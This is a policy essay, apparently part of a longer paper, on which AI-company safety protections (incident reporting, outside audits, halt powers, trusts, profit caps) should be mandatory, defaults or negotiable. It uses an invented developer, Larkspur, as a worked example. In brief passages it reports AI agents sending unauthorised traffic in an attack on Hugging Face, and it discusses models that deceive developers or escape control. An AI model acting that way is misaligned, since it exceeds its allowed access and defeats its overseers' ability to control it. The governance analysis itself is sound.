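| Safety body able to halt release | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Default |
| Trust's power to appoint directors | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Unknown | Negotiable |
| Profit cap | Mostly in money | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Negotiable |

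### What to make mandatory

A company that hides a serious incident avoids bad publicity but leaves the people who might be hurt by the next one uninformed. One mandatory reporting rule can cover every developer, but lawmakers have to define what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Congress passed a similar law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in 2022, and that four years later the definition of a "critical" incident was still not settled.

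Recent federal drafts have tried different definitions of an incident. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, did not require actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included such deception, as well as theft of a model or loss of control over it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That version would probably have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which California's SB 53 did not cover.

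Even a good definition can fail if the reporting period starts too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If a company had 15 days to report an incident after recognising it, that period would have started about two months after the first signs. A duty to report unexplained warning signs would remove most of this delay, but regulators would receive many false alarms.

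The penalty also has to exceed what a company gains by hiding an incident. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes fines of up to $1 million a day. At that rate, hiding an incident for 60 days could cost $60 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53.

Employees are often the only people who can tell a regulator about a hidden incident, so whistleblower protection makes the reporting rule easier to enforce. It has to be mandatory because an employee could otherwise sign away the right to report in exchange for severance pay, leaving the public to bear the risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, praises the Great American AI Act for industry-wide whistleblower rights that nobody could waive. The FRONTIER Act omitted these rights in July. It would let any member of the public report an incident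 confidentially, but an engineer who did so could still have lost her job.

A statute should require outside testing and let a regulator choose the tests and keep them current. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In a letter to the Senate that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups replied that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Schiff (2026) also argues, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that Congress must require independent monitors at every company. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But a later administration could abandon that requirement much more easily than Congress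 could repeal a statute.

Who pays the evaluators matters as much as whether a company hires them. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. But whether an evaluator gets another contract might still depend on them. If an evaluator earns $10 million a year from a laboratory, and a harsh report cuts the chance of renewal from 90 to 50 percent, that report costs it $4 million on average. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the laboratories pay into a common fund managed by an independent body. The SAFE AI Act would avoid the problem by using government evaluators.

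Public notice of changes to safety terms is the easiest of the four to justify. It costs almost nothing, suits every company, and can be checked by comparing two dates. SB 53 allows companies to publish a change after making it. A better rule would require notice of, say, 60 days before a company weakens its framework or a safety term in its charter, but let it strengthen either immediately. Under that rule, xAI would have had to give public notice before giving up its benefit status.

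### Defaults that should be hard to replace

A single voting threshold would affect companies very differently. If the law required a two-thirds vote to weaken a safety term, Anthropic's founders, who control 50.1 percent of the general votes, would need about a third of the remaining votes, while a founder with 70 percent at another company could act alone. At any company, raising the threshold only requires consent from more people who gain from the change. A sensible default would therefore combine a supermajority with a waiting period and a regulator's consent. The regulator could approve a different arrangement for a company with an unusual ownership structure.

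A mission-first duty would make directors put safety ahead of profit when they decide safety questions, as OpenAI's certificate of incorporation now does. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025) argued that OpenAI had to write this priority into its charter, because the nonprofit's power to appoint directors would not guarantee it. The paper also called for the charter to define safe AI in more detail and for an independent body, such as the attorneys general or a commission of experts, to enforce the duty.

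Stavros Gadinis argues in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026) that corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise". OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust both give decisions about safety to people committed to the mission, but neither determines what they decide. He finds the same limit in directors' duty of oversight, which "requires attention without specifying conclusions", and in securities law, which "demands candor without dictating substance". Meta's 2025 annual report, for example, had a single sentence on the risks of its AI work.

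The duty of oversight is particularly weak. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* explains that directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, for instance by consciously ignoring warning signs.

Gadinis thinks liability to outsiders can strengthen the board's duty to monitor. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that had harmed a teenager, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. He argues that after such verdicts, boards can no longer treat harm to users as an ordinary business risk and must monitor it. *Corporate Accountability for AI* (Petrin 2026) describes how harm to third parties can similarly lead to claims against directors. Such liability helps most with injuries common enough to produce lawsuits and less with a rare catastrophe, because the board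 will see no verdict before it happens.

Gadinis's argument supports giving directors explicit instructions, but it shows why a mandatory mission-first duty might achieve less than expected. Outsiders can seldom tell why a board made a decision, and directors could describe almost any cut to safety work as a budget matter. If the duty were a default instead, a company that wanted to opt out in favour of ordinary balancing would at least have to explain to a regulator what else would protect the public.

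Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) proposes the most developed mandate for boards. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures had not solved the conflict between safety and profit. As evidence, they cite the resignations in May 2024 of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI. They would amend state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on AI safety, with three independent directors who are experts in the field.

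The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require regular audits and hold managers to it. Fan and Nguyen base the committee on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies. They accept that start-ups would rather spend the money on their models, but think the danger justifies the cost.

Fan and Nguyen's safety committee would give a board expertise it might otherwise lack, and any outsider could check that the committee exists. But Fan and Nguyen don't give it the power to halt a release, so the full board could ignore its advice. The members would be independent of management, but investors could still elect them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, might keep the list of candidates. A state law about boards would not bind a company that incorporated elsewhere, and a rule for start-ups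 would not cover Google and Meta. If lawmakers copied Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, Anthropic would not have to form a safety committee.

It is also unclear how separate a mission guardian's directors should be from the company's. Research on European foundations supports some separation, but Fried and Reiter suspect separation might weaken the mission at OpenAI, because company directors who do not also serve on the Foundation's board might care less about its mission. Given such thin evidence, a majority of independent directors and an expert safety committee are a reasonable default for large developers, but a company should be able to use another arrangement if it persuades a regulator that the alternative would work better.

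### Terms to leave to founders and investors

A profit cap mainly affects how a company divides its money. Investors who accept a cap can ask for better terms in other parts of the deal, and a cap that suits a company that needs $100 million is unlikely to suit one that needs $100 billion. When a charity owns the profits above the cap, as OpenAI's nonprofit did, charity law already requires that it receive a fair price for giving them up.

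The best argument for treating a cap on investors' returns as a safety measure is that it makes risky bets less attractive. If a company has a 1 percent chance of returning 1,000 times its investors' money, that chance has an expected value of ten times their investment. With a cap of 100 times, the expected value falls to the amount they invested, so they would have less reason to push for a reckless race to dominate the industry. But a tax on extreme profits would have a similar effect on every company, and no company's board could remove it.

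The case for leaving a trust's power to negotiation is different, because the trust might protect the public very well or very badly. Requiring guardians at every company might address Fried and Reiter's warning that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little, but it would also spread the risk of "double trouble" to every company. Fried and Reiter don't recommend such a mandate, though they advise regulators not to count on most companies to adopt guardians voluntarily, at least unless investors can remove them.

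Founders should therefore be free to choose whether to create such a trust. But once a company has told employees and the public that a trust protects its mission, it should have to follow the same notice and amendment rules to remove the trust as it would for any other safety term. Otherwise a company could improve its reputation by creating a trust, then remove it before the trustees raise their first serious objection.

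### The power to halt a release

Larkspur, the invented developer, has a safety committee that can stop a release. Its new model has just failed a test of whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Fixing the model would take four months and cost $2 billion in lost sales. Releasing it now carries a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. But Larkspur is worth only $50 billion and cannot pay more than that, so its shareholders' expected loss is $500 million. An immediate release would therefore gain them $1.5 billion on average, but the committee orders a halt.

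If the committee's power is freely negotiable, the board can propose an amendment to abolish it, and holders of a majority of the stock can approve the amendment. If this takes six weeks, Larkspur would still avoid losing about $1.3 billion in sales, well above the $500 million, so the directors and shareholders have good reason to abolish the power.

Now suppose the committee is a statutory default, and removing it takes a two-thirds vote, a 90-day wait and a regulator's consent. After 90 days, an early release would save only about one month of sales, or $500 million, and the expected damages would cancel out that gain, so the waiting period alone would make the amendment pointless. If the repair took a year at the same monthly cost, the company could still gain $4.5 billion in sales after the wait, and the public would depend on the regulator to refuse consent.

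The altering rule would also have to cover less obvious ways Larkspur could weaken the committee, such as replacing its members, cutting its budget or rewriting the list of tests that trigger a halt. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company can grant a power to stop releases and then define the trigger so narrowly that it never applies. They would judge a supervisor's independence by who can dismiss it and who pays it. They would give an outside supervisor the power to stop very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. They think laboratories could begin by granting this power in a contract, but that it would need a statute to last.

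A legislature could instead make the halt mandatory by giving the government the power to order it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that this authority would take effect almost immediately, unlike most of the bill. Larkspur's shareholders could not then release a halted model by a vote.

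Much would depend on the wording. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Larkspur's model would meet the test for the type and size of harm, but Larkspur's lawyers could argue that a 1 percent chance is not "imminent". Hashim (2026) thinks the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

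A mandatory review also has a default, which applies when the regulator does nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory federal testing under which developers could release a model if the agency missed its deadline. If the agency had staff for ten reviews and received fifteen models, five could be released without a completed review. Under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval first, those five would wait. The public would be safer, but some harmless and useful models would be delayed because the agency lacked staff.

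| Treatment | How Larkspur could release the failed model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiable | The board and a bare majority of the stock abolish the committee | Everyone who votes gains |
| Default with a demanding altering rule | A two-thirds vote, a 90-day wait and the regulator's consent | Larkspur may pick lenient members, or the regulator may give in |
| Mandatory government power | Only if the government allows it | The regulator may lack staff or hold up safe models |

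The best arrangement probably combines the last two. Companies differ too much for one committee design to suit them all, but the government needs a narrow power to act when a committee fails. Developers also need the technical means to obey. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. That duty should be mandatory, because it suits every developer and inspectors could test compliance in a drill.

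### Objections to mandates

One objection to mandatory protections is that lawmakers may require the wrong structure. If Congress had required every large developer to copy OpenAI's design in 2022, they would all have had the kind of board that failed to remove Sam Altman a year later. Another reason to wait is that, according to Gadinis, public rules often start as companies' own practices. He argues that the EU AI Act largely reproduces the system of internal rules, reviews and monitoring that Microsoft had already built.

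Lawmakers can reduce this risk by mandating duties, such as reporting and testing, and leaving the structure of the board open. They could also let private bodies compete to work out the details. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* traces this idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators find ways to meet them. The Foundation expects developers to avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers might also avoid strict ones, so the plan depends on the government being willing to withdraw licences from lenient verifiers.

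Another objection is that mandates favour large companies. A $5 million audit would take 1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.01 percent at one that earns $50 billion. Fan and Nguyen's committee would be a heavy burden for a start-up with twenty employees.

The usual answer is to vary the duties with the developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under that version of the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace* explains, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to report incidents. Only those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also need an annual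 audit. If each audit cost $5 million, three would add 1.5 percent to that spending. The audit requirement would fall on companies that could afford it, though some might keep their spending just below $1 billion.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Schuett's argument that pausing development is so expensive that companies have strong incentives to comply only superficially. A mandatory safety committee could meet every month, file its minutes and never change a decision. Regulators can fail in the same way. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

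They suggest asking a company for things that a communications team cannot invent: the name of the person who made each decision, the date an arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders can measure, and proof that someone has used or tested the power to stop. They consider the most useful number to be how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company could stage a few easy challenges to improve this number, so an outside supervisor would have to read some of the records. The risk of box-ticking is therefore a good reason to prefer mandates that outsiders can test, rather than to avoid mandates altogether.

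The last objection is that strict rules might drive companies elsewhere. Congress could forbid any company to offer a very powerful model in the United States unless its charter contained certain safety terms, and a company could not escape that rule by reincorporating. But the rule would not reach a foreign developer that sold nothing in the country, or one that kept a dangerous model for its own use abroad. Many politicians find the objection persuasive because they fear losing ground to China. It is a weak objection to incident reports, whistleblower rights and public notice, which barely slow a company down, but outside testing and halts do take time. If testing added two weeks to a six-month development cycle, the cycle would be about 8 percent longer than an untested rival's.

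### Where people would sort differently

Someone who thinks a single release could kill millions would make the halting committee mandatory and accept that it would delay many harmless models. Hashim and colleagues praise the SAFE AI Act for going further, because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research.

Someone who distrusts regulators would sort the same protections differently, perhaps keeping the 90-day wait and the public notice but dropping the regulator's consent. Officials can be short of staff, open to lobbying or more interested in local jobs than in safety. In the Larkspur example, the wait and the notice alone would still work for a four-month repair but not for a twelve-month one.

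A contractarian would probably leave independent directors to negotiation, reasoning that investors will pay more for a company with a good board. That argument is fair if the directors are there to protect shareholders, but weaker if lawmakers want them to protect the public.

People who accept all six criteria may still disagree about Anthropic's trust. Someone who sees it as a private experiment would let its designers end it whenever they liked. But if people think the trust led employees to join the company and officials to have confidence in it, they would want a regulator's consent before the founders and staff could remove the trust.
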